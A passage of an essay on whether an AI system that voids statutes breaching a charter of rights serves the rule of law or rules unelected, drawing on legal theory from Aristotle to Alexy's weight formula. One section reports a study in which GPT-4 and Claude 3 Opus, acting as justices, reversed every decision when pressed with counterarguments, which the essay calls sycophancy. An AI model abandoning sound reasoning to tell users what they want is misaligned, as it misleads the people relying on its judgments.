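# Is a machine that enforces rights the rule of law or an unelected ruler?

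## The ideal of government by laws, and the case to be judged

The rule of law is the principle that those who govern must themselves act under known laws. An older phrase for much the same ideal is "a government of laws and not of men". In many countries, courts protect part of this ideal through judicial review, the power to set aside a statute or official act that conflicts with a constitution or bill of rights. Some people now propose giving that power to an AI system. A machine enforcer is an AI system that rules on whether a law or official act breaches a rights norm, and whose rulings take effect without a human decision. One built today would probably run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and write arguments in ordinary language.

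Defenders of a machine that enforces rights call it government by laws in the full sense, because the norms stay fixed and the machine has no relatives to favour and no election to win. Critics call it rule by an agent that nobody elected and nobody can hold to account. An agent has goals, forms beliefs and chooses actions to reach those goals, and whether an AI system is one is disputed.

### A charter and a vote

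Suppose a country's charter of rights has two clauses. The first forbids the police to hold anyone for more than 48 hours without a hearing, and the second forbids the state to restrict peaceful assembly unreasonably. The elected legislature votes 58 to 42 for a security act. One section lets the police hold suspects for 96 hours before any hearing, and another bans assemblies within 500 metres of parliament. The machine enforcer finds a breach in each section and voids both without the signature of a judge or minister.

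The 48-hour limit is a rule. It settles cases in advance, so anyone can see that 96 hours is too long. The word "unreasonably" makes the assembly clause a standard, which leaves the decision to whoever applies it. That person must decide whether 500 metres is too far, whether 200 would be acceptable, and whether it matters that legislators can no longer hear the crowd or that a crowd broke their windows last year. Two careful people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. When a norm does not settle a case, lawyers use the word discretion for the choice left to whoever applies it. The machine enforcer's two decisions look alike on paper and have the same legal effect, but only the one on assemblies involved any real discretion.

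### What "not of men" excluded

Aristotle asks in *Politics* whether the best law or the best man should rule, and argues both sides. He first defends rule by the best man on the grounds that laws are written only in general terms. Physicians in Egypt could alter a treatment after the fourth day, and a doctor who could never depart from the book would be a poor one. He then answers in defense of law that physicians have no motive to cheat their patients, whereas magistrates do many things from spite and partiality. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would rather be treated by the book.

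This is the source of the line that law is "reason unaffected by desire", in Benjamin Jowett's translation. WIST, an online collection of quotations, also prints an 1877 version by Bolland, "Intellect without animal impulses". The difference matters for a machine, because a computer has no animal impulses but might still pursue goals. The Greek word is *orexis*, Aristotle's general term for desire, which favours Jowett's translation and the stricter test that law be free of desire of any kind.

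Aristotle presents much of this as what people argue, and he never proposes doing without human judges. In his account, rulers should be "guardians and ministers of the law", and the law trains officers to decide, to the best of their judgment, what it leaves undecided. He also gives an argument for having many such judges, since many pairs of eyes see better than one. That argument is hard to reconcile with a single system that decides every case in the country.

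The English republican James Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), focused on interest rather than passion. He defined government in two ways. In the first, people found and preserve a civil society on the common interest, which he called "the empire of laws, and not of men". In the second, one man or a few men rule a nation for their private interest. Harrington called this an empire of men even though it has laws, because the rulers made the laws to suit themselves. A judge who applies those laws faithfully cannot fix this problem, and neither can a machine that follows its norms faithfully if its makers wrote them, or shaped how it interprets them, for their own benefit.

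Harrington was answering Thomas Hobbes, who had mocked the idea of government by laws in *Leviathan*. Hobbes argued that people fear the hands and swords behind the law, not the law itself, which is only words and paper. Harrington conceded that a magistrate is to the law what a gunner is to his cannon, but he thought it silly to conclude that an army facing a battery fears only the gunner. His comparison still assumes that a person must always enforce the law.

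The phrase reached a working constitution in Massachusetts in 1780. The Commonwealth Museum's *John Adams & The Constitution of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 1780* prints the text and credits Adams as its principal author. Article XXX of the Declaration of Rights forbids the legislative, executive and judicial departments to exercise one another's powers, "to the end it may be a government of laws, and not of men". Adams described the opposite in *Government of Laws, Not Men*, an extract from the *Novanglus* letters, which he wrote before the Revolution. In an empire, he explained, whatever pleases the prince has the force of law, whether or not it is written down, while even an absolute monarch must let parliaments register his edicts.

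Philosophers in this republican tradition say the prince's subjects live under domination, meaning that he has the power to interfere with them and they do not control that power. Even a kind prince dominates his subjects, because only his kindness protects them.

Two other articles of the same Declaration can be cited for and against machine enforcement. Article XXIX gives every citizen the right to judges "as free, impartial, and independent as the lot of humanity will admit". A defender of machine enforcement can argue that human limits no longer have to apply. Article V, however, makes all officers, including judges, the people's "substitutes and agents", accountable to them at all times. Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Adams evidently saw no conflict between laws ruling and officials answering for how they applied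 them. He sought a government of laws by dividing power among people and making them answerable. It did not occur to him, any more than to Aristotle or Harrington, to remove the people altogether, as machine enforcement would on a more literal reading of "not of men".

### The thin sense of the rule of law

Modern legal theory has a more exact version of the ideal. In the thin sense, the rule of law is government through general, public, clear, stable and prospective rules that officials actually follow, whatever the rules say. (Thicker versions add requirements about content, usually human rights.) The best-known account is that of the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Fuller invented a hapless King Rex who tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight different ways. Each failure corresponds to a principle:

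1. Generality: officials decide by rules and do not make up each case as it comes.
2. Publicity: the people who must follow the rules can find out what they are.
3. Prospectivity: rules govern what people do next, and do not reach back to punish what they have already done.
4. Clarity: people can understand what the rules require.
5. Consistency: the rules do not contradict one another.
6. Possibility: people are able to do what the rules require.
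7. Constancy: the rules do not change so often that people cannot plan by them.
8. Congruence: what officials decide matches the law as announced.

The first seven concern the rules themselves, and in the example they apply more to the charter and the security act than to the enforcer. Congruence depends on the enforcer. A police force that holds suspects for 60 hours under a published 48-hour limit violates congruence, however well lawmakers drafted the limit. Such failures can come from corruption or from noise, the unwanted variation between decisions in like cases, as when two honest judges rule differently on the same facts because one of them is tired. If a machine enforcer reduced both, it would serve the thin rule of law, which would be a good argument in its favor.

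But none of Fuller's eight principles requires the people or machine applying the rules to be elected or answer to voters. An enforcer could satisfy all eight without answering the critics' complaint, so it could be both the rule of law and an unelected ruler. The critics need a separate argument, and constitutional lawyers have been refining one for more than sixty years.

### The counter-majoritarian objection

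Alexander Bickel, an American constitutional scholar, gave that argument its modern name in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). The counter-majoritarian objection is that unelected judges act undemocratically when they set aside what elected representatives have decided. In a passage quoted in The American Prospect (2005), Bickel calls judicial review "a counter-majoritarian force in our system". When the Supreme Court strikes down a statute, he writes, it thwarts the representatives of the people "of the here and now" and exercises control against the prevailing majority. Barry Friedman, in *Countermajoritarian Difficulty* (1998), states the same problem in terms of accountability, saying that if democracy means responsiveness to the popular will, a branch of government that does not answer to the people needs explaining.

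Bickel did not number his steps. Set out in order, the objection has five premises:

1. The body that decides is unelected.
2. It sets aside an act that an elected majority has passed.
3. The norm that it applies does not settle the question.
4. The body therefore decides by its own judgment.
5. Voters cannot readily reverse the decision.

On such a question, an unelected body's judgment therefore prevails over the majority's, and the majority has no easy way to reverse it.

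The third premise matters because, where a norm does settle the question, the people who adopted it made the decision, and the body only reports the result. One may still dislike being bound by a charter that an earlier generation wrote, but that complaint applies to charters no matter who enforces them. The fifth premise is about remedies. An override is a legal power of elected bodies or voters to set aside an enforcer's decision. Where people can use one without extraordinary effort, the decision is more like a strong objection that the legislature may answer.

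The objection applies differently to the machine enforcer's two decisions on the security act. The first two premises hold for both decisions, and the fifth depends on whether the country has an override. On detention, the third premise fails, and so does the fourth, because the 48-hour figure came from the charter and the machine added nothing to it. On the assembly ban, the third premise holds, and critics can say that 58 elected members thought 500 metres reasonable and the machine's judgment prevailed over theirs.

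Some scholars reject the objection even against human judges. Robert Hughes explains in *Judicial Democracy* (2019) that it rests on a view of democracy as self-government through legislation by majority rule, which he rejects. Erwin Chemerinsky (2012), in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, called the long scholarly effort to reconcile judicial review with democracy a misguided and impossible quest. A contributor to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the US Supreme Court, adds that Bickel himself had disowned the book's core argument by the end of his career, but his change of mind does not weaken the five premises.

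### Courts that "can will nothing"

The classic defence of judicial review denies the fourth premise. Alexander Hamilton made it in *The Federalist 78* (1788), while defending the proposed US Constitution, under which federal judges would hold office for as long as they behaved well. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". He argued that the people made the constitution and legislators are their deputies, so a statute that exceeds the deputies' commission is void. A judge who disregards such a statute follows the people's decision over their deputies' and does not place the court above the legislature. The people can change the constitution by a "solemn and authoritative act", but until they do, it binds the majority too.

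The fourth premise uses "judgment" for what Hamilton would call will. In his terms, a judge exercises judgment when he finds out what the law means, and will when he puts his own pleasure in its place. The objection is that where a norm is open, judges exercise will and call it judgment.

Hamilton anticipated this objection. He answered that judges could do the same when they read any ordinary statute, so the objection, if it proved anything, would prove that there should be no separate judges at all. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants courts for everyday cases, but it does not show that judges have no will. Later in the same essay, he asks that "strict rules and precedents" bind judges to prevent arbitrary discretion, a precaution that would be unnecessary if they had no will.

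U.S. Chief Justice John Marshall went further in *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (1824). Ohio had taxed the Bank, which Congress had chartered, and state officers had taken the money. Ohio's side argued that Congress would have said so in the charter if it had wanted to exempt the Bank's business from state taxes. Marshall held that the exemption followed from the Bank's purpose, and that courts were as bound to enforce it as if Congress had spelled it out. He wrote that courts "are the mere instruments of the law, and can will nothing", and that judges have only a "legal discretion", which they exercise in discerning the course the law has already prescribed.

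This is an odd case in which to make the claim, because Marshall was inferring a term that Congress had left out, and the inference, however good, was his own. Justice William Johnson dissented over the Bank's right to sue in the federal courts, which the Federal Judicial Center's *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (2020) gives as the central question in the case. He remarked that "the policy of the decision is obvious" if the Bank was to survive. Johnson had heard the same arguments as Marshall, but he saw a purpose behind a decision that Marshall attributed to the law alone.

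Hamilton's and Marshall's sentences, then, are easier to believe as an account of what the office demands of judges than as reports on how judges behave. This is why a machine's defenders think it would complete the argument. Nobody can remove a judge's will, but perhaps an engineer can build an enforcer that never had one. "Can will nothing" would literally describe such a machine, and the fourth premise would fail. The machine would still be unelected and would still set aside what a majority had passed, but those facts would be weaker objections. When a statute reaches its expiry date, it lapses without a vote, and nobody objects that this is undemocratic.

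But Hamilton also wrote, in the same sentence, that courts lack force, and here a machine enforcer may do worse than a court. Courts depend on the executive to carry out their judgments, and an official who thinks a judgment monstrous can refuse. Hamilton's confidence in judges rested on this weakness. He wrote that liberty had nothing to fear from the judiciary alone, but everything to fear from its union with either of the other departments. A machine enforcer's decision takes legal effect without a human decision. If its designers also connected it to the locks on the cells, or to the system that issues police orders, it would have a kind of force that no court has had.

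The comparison with the expiry date works well enough for the 48-hour limit. It is much weaker for the assembly ban, because the charter doesn't specify how far from parliament is too far. If the machine has no will, its answer that 500 metres is unreasonable came from somewhere else, perhaps from the text engineers trained it on or the instructions they gave it. The critics will then say that whoever supplied the answer was the real lawgiver.

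## Finding what the fixed norms leave to be decided

Whether the critics are right about who really makes the law depends on how much a charter leaves undecided. Lawyers were arguing about that long before anyone could build a machine to enforce it.

### Who explains the law

Thomas Hobbes's remark that laws are only words and paper comes from *Of the Kingdome of Darknesse*, the last part of *Leviathan*, where he lists errors he blames on Aristotle. One is the belief that in a well-ordered commonwealth "not Men should govern, but the Laws". Hobbes thought this belief dangerous as well as silly, because people who hold it will side with anyone who calls a ruler they dislike a tyrant, and will think it lawful to make war on that ruler.

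A few paragraphs later, he writes that no philosopher denies that the power of making laws includes "the Power of Explaining them when there is need". A private person who interprets the law without the sovereign's permission is therefore taking some of the sovereign's power. Handing enforcement to a machine does not remove the power to interpret the law, since a computer has to interpret the words just as a person does.

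Benjamin Hoadly, Bishop of Bangor, went further in *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, a sermon he preached before the king in 1717. He argued that no human being may claim the last word on what Christ's laws mean. Whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law, he said, is "truly the Law-giver, to all Intents and Purposes", rather than the person who first wrote or spoke it.

Lawyers tend to quote that sentence alone, but Hoadly went on to say that it does not hold for ordinary legislation. Legislators can see what interpreters do with their laws, and can "resume the Interpretation into their own Hands". Hoadly thought Christ never intervenes to correct a misreading, so anyone with the final say over his laws would rule in his place. The people who wrote an old charter cannot intervene either. Whether anyone else can correct a misreading for them depends on how hard the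 charter is to amend and whether the country has an override. A machine enforcer would be a lawgiver in Hoadly's sense only where the charter leaves it something to interpret and nobody can overrule its interpretation.

Hoadly's sermon opens by observing that a word can keep its sound while its meaning changes. St James used "religion" to mean virtue and charity, but Hoadly complained that by 1717 most countries used it for almost everything except those two. Likewise, a charter's norms can be fixed in writing for a century while "peaceful" and "unreasonably" come to mean something else to its readers. Somebody then has to choose between the old meaning and the new one. An LLM that learned its English mostly from recent text would probably favour the new one, unless its makers instructed it to use the old.

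### Slot machines and vehicles in the park

In 1908 the American jurist Roscoe Pound accused judges of behaving like machines in an article whose title, *Mechanical Jurisprudence*, was a phrase he coined. Howard Dean's encyclopedia entry of the same name explains that people used the phrase against judges who deduced results from conceptions they had never examined, ignored the practical consequences, and understated how much law they were making themselves. Elsewhere Pound sets out the theory he was attacking, which held that a judge merely applies an existing rule. Lawyers disagreed only about whether the rule came from the sovereign, natural law or earlier decisions. To describe this theory, Pound borrowed a German writer's image of the court as "a sort of judicial slot machine".

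Pound did not object to order in the law. His article opens by quoting Sir Frederick Pollock, who held that modern societies demand exact and equal justice and that law must become somewhat artificial to provide it. The criticism that applies to a machine enforcer is that judges understated how much they were choosing and attributed the results to the machinery of the law. With a real machine, it would be even easier to mistake a choice for a deduction.

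In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the account that most lawyers now start from. General words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe where competent speakers disagree about whether they apply. Hart called this feature of language open texture. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers a family car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric car.

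Hart gave two reasons why no drafter can get rid of it. People cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. When the first toy car arrives at the park gate, somebody has to choose between the quiet of the park and the pleasure of the children, because the drafters never made that choice. A powerful computer could help a great deal with the facts by listing thousands of cases that no drafter would think of, but the list would not show what the drafters wanted in those cases, since they had no view. Hart still thought that rules bind and that they settle most cases, and he rejected extreme scepticism about rules as well as the slot machine.

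### What a number leaves open

A speed limit seems unlikely to have open texture. Speeding is usually a strict-liability offence, meaning that a driver is liable whatever the reason, so a program should only have to compare the car's speed with the limit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which two of them presented at Stanford Law School in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The data came from a sensor that recorded a car's actual speed over an hour-long commute, according to *Strict-ish liability*, an Oxford blog post about the experiment.

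The programmers worked separately. The researchers told some of them to enforce the letter of the law and others its intent, and gave a third group a written specification that had passed a legal review. Everyone had the same car, the same trip and the same limits. The number of tickets the programs issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The specification narrowed the differences within its group but did not remove them.

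*Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) gives part of the explanation. An officer with a speed gun cannot track a car continuously, while a sensor produces an unbroken stream of samples. The programmers had to decide whether to count each sample as a separate offence or a whole stretch of speeding as one, and whether a longer stretch was worse. Manual enforcement had seldom required anyone to answer these questions. As with Hart's toy car, a new technology raised a question that the rule's drafters had no occasion to consider. The programmers had no legal training, and a legislature could settle the counting problem in a sentence, but only after noticing it.

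The charter's 48-hour limit has similar gaps. It doesn't specify whether the clock starts at the arrest or at the police station, whether it stops while a suspect is in surgery, or whether five minutes with a judge on a video link counts as a hearing. If 52 programmers coded the clause separately, they would probably disagree about all three.

None of this changes the result for the security act. A section that lets the police hold any suspect for 96 hours before a hearing breaches the limit whether the clock starts in the street or at the station, and whether or not it stops for surgery. So a norm can leave many questions open and still settle the case. A fairly simple check is to list the readings that a competent lawyer could defend, apply each one, and see whether the result changes. If it never does, the charter has settled the matter. If the act instead allowed 50 hours from the moment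 of arrest, it would breach the limit on one reading of when the clock starts and might comply on another, so the machine would be supplying the answer.

A charter can settle that a law breaches a right without settling the remedy. In the example, the machine voids the whole section. It could have cut 96 hours to 48, or given the legislature six months to amend the act. If the charter does not specify which remedy to use, the machine's designers made that choice.

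### Weighing the assembly ban

The ban on assemblies within 500 metres of parliament fails this check because some defensible readings of "unreasonably" allow it and others do not. Many courts apply a proportionality test to such clauses. To pass, a measure that limits a right must be suitable for its aim, be necessary, and achieve enough to justify the harm to the right. If a 200-metre ban would protect parliament equally well, the 500-metre ban is unnecessary and fails without any weighing. If the extra distance brings extra security, somebody has to weigh that security against the harm to the right.

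Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, has turned the weighing into something close to an algorithm. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, distinguishes two ways of applying law. Subsumption places a case under a rule by deduction, as with 96 hours and the 48-hour limit. Balancing compares two principles that conflict, here free assembly and public security, on the basis that the greater the harm to one, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He expresses the comparison in what he calls the weight formula:

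W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

Assembly is on the top line and security on the bottom:

- I₁ is how seriously the ban interferes with assembly. I₂ is how important the security gain is, which Alexy measures by asking how badly security would suffer without the ban.
- W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two principles in the abstract, apart from any case. The right to life, for instance, weighs more than a general freedom to do as one likes. Where the two weights are equal, they cancel out.
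- R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.

Alexy scores interference and importance as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). He scores the reliability of an assumption as 1 if it is certain, ½ if it is plausible, and ¼ if it is only not evidently false. W, on the left, is the weight of assembly in this case. If W is above 1, assembly prevails and the ban falls, and if W is below 1, the ban stands.

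Suppose the abstract weights are equal and nobody disputes the facts. If the ban is a serious interference and the security gain is moderate, W is 4/2, or 2, and the ban is void. If the interference is only moderate, W is 2/2, or 1, which is a tie. Alexy treats a tie as a case of discretion and says that it matters greatly for the boundary between the powers of a constitutional court and those of the legislature. In a worked example in *The Construction of Constitutional Rights* (Alexy 2012), the complaint fails on a tie, so on that approach the ban would stand. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* also finds that the usual definition of proportionality gives the government the benefit of the doubt, but points out that this is a substantive choice that does not follow from the structure of the test. Drafters of a charter who distrusted legislatures could decide that a tie voids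 the law.

Last year's broken windows affect R₂, the reliability of the legislature's assumption that a crowd 500 metres away would not have broken them. The table keeps the security gain at moderate and treats the effect on assembly as certain.

| Interference with assembly | Security claim certain (1) | Security claim plausible (½) | Security claim not evidently false (¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious (4) | W = 2, void | W = 4, void | W = 8, void |
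| Moderate (2) | W = 1, tie, ban stands | W = 2, void | W = 4, void |
| Light (1) | W = ½, ban stands | W = 1, tie, ban stands | W = 2, void |

The ban is struck down in six cells and upheld in three. Any computer can do the arithmetic without discretion, but the word "unreasonably" doesn't determine which row it should use.

### Who assigns the grades

Alexy acknowledges that the real premises of the formula are judgments, not numbers. Critics of balancing think this concedes their objection. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for weighing, so judges do it either arbitrarily or out of habit. Bernhard Schlink, a German constitutional lawyer, thought that in the end only the subjectivity of the person applying the test could decide the matter.

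Alexy answers with cases from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with producers' freedom to pursue their trade and, given the serious health risks of smoking, called the outcome obvious. A harder case involved the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks, which the Constitutional Court regarded as a serious interference with free expression. "Born murderer" belonged to a running joke about several people's names, so the court rated the harm to the officer as moderate at most. That gives 4/2, and the magazine won on that point. The court considered "cripple" a serious humiliation, which gives 4/4, a tie, and the officer kept that part of his damages.

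The judges gave reasons for each of these grades, and other people can argue with those reasons. Alexy is right that a judgment can be contestable without being arbitrary. But he also concedes that one could dispute whether "born murderer" was only a moderate harm, and moving it up one grade would have changed the result. He has shown that people can grade rationally, but not that there is one correct grade. His defence also relies on people justifying their grades in argument with others. A machine that outputs a 4 has not done this, although it might also output reasons.

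The formula can at least show where the judgment lies. When the German court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, it called the legislature's factual assumptions "maintainable", which Alexy scores as ½. It never graded the interference with liberty, so Alexy works out that grade from the result. The gain to public health could score no more than 4, and 4 × ½ is 2, so the court could uphold the ban only if the interference scored 2 or less. Anyone could audit a machine enforcer in the same way if its makers published its rulings and most of the formula's terms. But the same arithmetic would let a judge or an engineer start from the result they wanted and fill in the grades afterwards.

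The choice of scale can also affect the outcome. When only I₁ and I₂ are compared, any rising series of numbers produces the same winner, but this may not hold once reliability is included. For example, a ban might cause a certain, moderate interference with assembly for a serious security gain that is only plausible. On Alexy's scale, W is 2 / (4 × ½), which is 1, and the ban survives on a tie. If "serious" is scored as 3 instead of 4, W is 2 / (3 × ½), about 1.33, and the ban is void.

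Alexy doubles the numbers because he thinks the resistance of a right should grow faster than the interference with it. On a nine-grade version of his scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub comes out at 256. His view of rights seems sensible, but it is not a measurement. Scholars still disagree about what sort of scale this is. *On Apples and Oranges*, part of a dispute about balancing, examines whether the three grades are closer to an ordinal scale or a cardinal one. An ordinal scale only ranks things, while multiplying grades makes sense only on a cardinal scale, where the distances between them have meaning.

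Alexy denies that anyone can measure interferences with rights on a cardinal scale from 0 to 1, and he uses the numbers to illustrate how the reasoning fits together. He also thinks nine grades is about the limit, because nobody can justify a grade that nobody understands, such as "seriously slightly moderate". A machine that scored the assembly ban at 0.63 and multiplied everything out would rely on a precision that he rules out.

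### Two models as Supreme Court justices

Engineers could fix the grades in advance or let a model assign them case by case. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), law professors Andrew Coan and Harry Surden tried something close to the second option. They put the questions from two US Supreme Court cases to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the best LLMs. One was whether all bans on elective abortion before the foetus is viable are unconstitutional. The other was whether the Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions.

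Each model had to play a Supreme Court justice and write a three-page opinion that opened with a clear yes or no. The professors posed each question in four ways:

1. The prompt named no method of interpretation.
2. It asked for the liberal approach of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, who let the constitution's meaning develop over time.
3. It asked, in one line, for originalism, which goes by what the text meant to the public when it became law.
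4. It asked for originalism again, but added a paragraph saying that the original meaning often runs out. On this version it counts as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise a judge may turn to precedent, prudence and moral reasoning.

The two models always agreed with each other. On abortion, they rejected the right under the one-line originalist prompt and protected it under the other three, so adding a paragraph to the originalist prompt reversed the result. On university admissions, both models kept *Grutter* when the prompt named no method or asked for the liberal approach, and overruled it under the one-line originalist prompt. For the longer originalist prompt, the article reports votes to overrule in its table but adherence to precedent in its text, so the abortion results are clearer evidence.

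The professors were surprised that the models told to be originalists found race-conscious admissions unconstitutional. They describe a fairly strong academic consensus that such admissions are consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. They tentatively suggest that the models picked up conservative politics along with originalism because the two appear together in the training text. If so, telling the models to apply the original meaning also led them to apply political views that the instruction didn't mention.

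Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments and told them to reconsider. Both models reversed their decisions in all eight cases. AI researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. The instruction may have encouraged it. In the abortion example, the prompt listed points on one side only and ended by asking the model to "rewrite your decision", which a human clerk might also take as a hint to change the outcome. The professors describe the exercise as a simple illustration, not a robust experiment. They did not supply the parties' briefs. They also did not run each prompt hundreds of times, so the exercise provides little evidence of how much answers vary between runs.

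The models are also old. A newer one may well keep its answer when a student argues against it, and engineers can test whether it does. But a model that answers as an originalist when told to is following instructions, and a better model would presumably follow them more faithfully. Its answers would depend just as much on the stated method, and so on whoever writes the instructions, whatever their interests.

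Leaving the method out does not solve the problem. Coan and Surden also asked the two models whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the lodging of soldiers in private homes, would let the governor of Colorado move into someone's house uninvited. The models disagreed because one took the word "soldier" literally and the other did not. A user of either model would not have seen that it had made a choice, or which other choices went with it, such as whether to follow the words or their purpose and whether to count practical consequences.

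From all this they derive a "law of conservation of judgment": value judgments removed from one stage of constitutional interpretation reappear at another. They call the comparison with physics rough, and taken literally the law is wrong, because the people who wrote "48 hours" made a judgment once, and officials can then decide thousands of ordinary cases without making it again. But the law is still good advice on where to look. If a machine appears to have decided an open question without any value judgment, someone should look for one in the prompt, the training text or the scale.

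Some judges and scholars have proposed a more modest use for LLMs, asking them what ordinary people mean by a word in a statute. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that inferring ordinary meaning itself requires discretionary decisions, that applying legal terms always involves values, and that meaning gathered from a crowd has no democratic authority. The last objection is a particular problem in the case of the assembly ban. Even if an LLM could reliably report that most people would call 500 metres unreasonable, its report would be equivalent to an opinion poll, weighed against a vote of 58 to 42 in an elected legislature.

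### Making the norms settle more

Defenders of machine enforcement can reply that the argument so far focuses on hard cases. Surden himself made a version of that reply in 2011, in an article on his "variable determinacy thesis". As Coan and Surden summarise it, many areas of law are indeterminate but others are much less so, and scholars have largely overlooked the areas that suit computers. Tax is a good example. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code. The language is designed to mirror the tax code clause by clause, as if the tax code were already a program for lawyers and accountants to execute.

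Constitutional law has easy cases too, and Coan and Surden suggest that LLMs might help to sort them from the hard ones. But sorting is itself a decision, and a machine that classes the assembly ban as "easy" has largely decided it. As a safeguard, Coan and Surden recommend that any judge who uses an LLM ask the same question in several different ways and see whether the answer changes. This is much like trying every defensible reading of the 48-hour limit, except that the prompt varies instead of the reading. An answer that stays the same under every framing is some evidence that the norm determines it, but not proof, because models trained on similar text can share a bias. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus agreed with each other on every version of two questions that have divided American lawyers for decades.

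Jack Kieffaber gives the most confident defence in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025). He imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the statutes and an LLM called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask it in advance whether something they plan to do is legal, and it will rule exactly as it answered if they go ahead. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who hold that judges should go by the enacted words, have to regard this as a utopia. But he stipulates that Judge.AI "interprets words with perfect mathematical accuracy", and asks readers to assume that it works. That assumption does little harm when a rule sets a limit of 48 hours, but when a rule uses the word "unreasonably", it presupposes that the word already contains a correct distance, which is what is in dispute. His republic is also an easier case than the machine enforcer, because Judge.AI applies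 ordinary statutes and legislators who dislike a reading can amend the text, as in Hoadly's exception for human society.

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett offer a more practical answer in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They expect lawmakers to state a general goal and machines to turn it into precise orders for each situation, which they call microdirectives. A driver, for example, would no longer have to guess what speed is reasonable, because a display in the car would show the legal speed for that road, weather and hour. Such an order would be as clear as a rule and would fit the circumstances as a standard is meant to.

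Under the assembly clause, for example, the organisers of a march might enter the date, the route and the expected numbers. The system would check the record of past marches and the number of police on duty, then require the crowd to stay 180 metres from parliament that night. The organisers would know exactly what was required of them, which is an improvement on waiting to find out what a court thinks is reasonable.

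To produce the 180, however, the system needs a rate for trading the risk of a broken window against loss of audience. Better prediction cannot supply that rate. It addresses Hart's worry about unforeseen facts but not his worry about undecided aims. In ordinary regulation, the legislature can set the rate as part of the goal. But a charter of rights exists to limit the legislature, so if the 58 members set the rate, they would be setting the limits on their own power. If the engineers set it, or the model learns it from its training text, the critics are right about who makes the law.

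The people who wrote the charter could set the limit themselves, perhaps by adding that no law may keep a peaceful assembly more than 100 metres from parliament. A machine could enforce that clause against the 500-metre ban as simply as it enforces the 48-hour limit, and the majority that adopted the charter would have made the choice. But the number would not fit some cases, such as a credible bomb threat or a march so large that the police cannot hold it at 100 metres. For detention, they could add a page of definitions that says when the time limit starts and what counts as a hearing. The speed-limit experiment suggests that such a page would remove many of the disagreements but not all.

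The wording also raises a political difficulty. People who draft charters often write "unreasonably" because they could not agree on anything more exact. If a machine then sets a specific distance, it makes a choice that the drafters could not agree on.

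## Testing whether its decisions can be predicted

Even a distance limit that nobody voted for would help people plan a march, provided the enforcer kept to it. They have to hire coaches weeks before any ruling on the 500-metre ban, just as the police have to know before making an arrest how long they may hold a suspect. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, by the philosopher John Tasioulas, derives Fuller's principle of congruence from this need. Published law cannot guide anyone's choices if officials decide by something else. Human judges often depart from published law, so defenders of machine enforcement have a strong argument here.

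### How much human judges vary

In a 1981 study, researchers gave 200 judges the same 16 hypothetical criminal cases. The judges all agreed on a prison term in only three, according to a University of Chicago podcast with the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein. In one case, the average sentence was 8.5 years and the longest was life.

Sunstein wrote a book about such variation, *Noise* (2021), with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony. As Tasioulas reports, they distinguish three kinds:

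- Occasion noise: the same judge decides like cases differently for irrelevant reasons, such as a football defeat at the weekend.
- Level noise: some judges are more severe than others on average.
- Pattern noise: judges differ in which cases they treat severely. One is harsh towards racial minorities and lenient towards middle-class offenders, and another is the reverse.

The most striking example is the US asylum system. Among judges who were assigned cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The random assignment makes it unlikely that the stricter judge simply saw weaker applications. But these two judges are the extremes, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart two typical judges are.

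Some of this noise is predictable. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, by Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, starts from disparities by judge, region and nationality that legal scholars had already found. A lawyer who knows which judge has the case can use these disparities to estimate a client's chances, but someone deciding whether to flee to the United States can't, because the case has no judge yet.

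Judges can decide identical cases differently without breaking the law. If one judge upholds a 300-metre ban on assemblies and another rejects an identical one, both decisions may fall within the range that "unreasonably" leaves open. The marchers whose ban was upheld would think this unfair. Tasioulas thinks it debatable whether variation within that range violates the rule of law at all, but he is willing to assume that it does for the sake of argument.

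### Trading noise for bias

A biased enforcer can still be predictable, so less noise does not always mean better decisions. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare judgments to shots at a target. A team whose shots land close together but off centre is biased, yet anyone could predict roughly where its next shot will land.

A formula relates bias and noise to overall error:

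error = bias² + noise²

Error here is the average squared mistake, bias is the average mistake, and noise is the standard deviation of the mistakes. Suppose a suspect's true chance of absconding is 0.30. Human judges estimate it at 0.35 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A machine estimates it at 0.45 every time.

| | Bias | Noise | Bias² + noise² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bench | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0025 + 0.0400 = 0.0425 |
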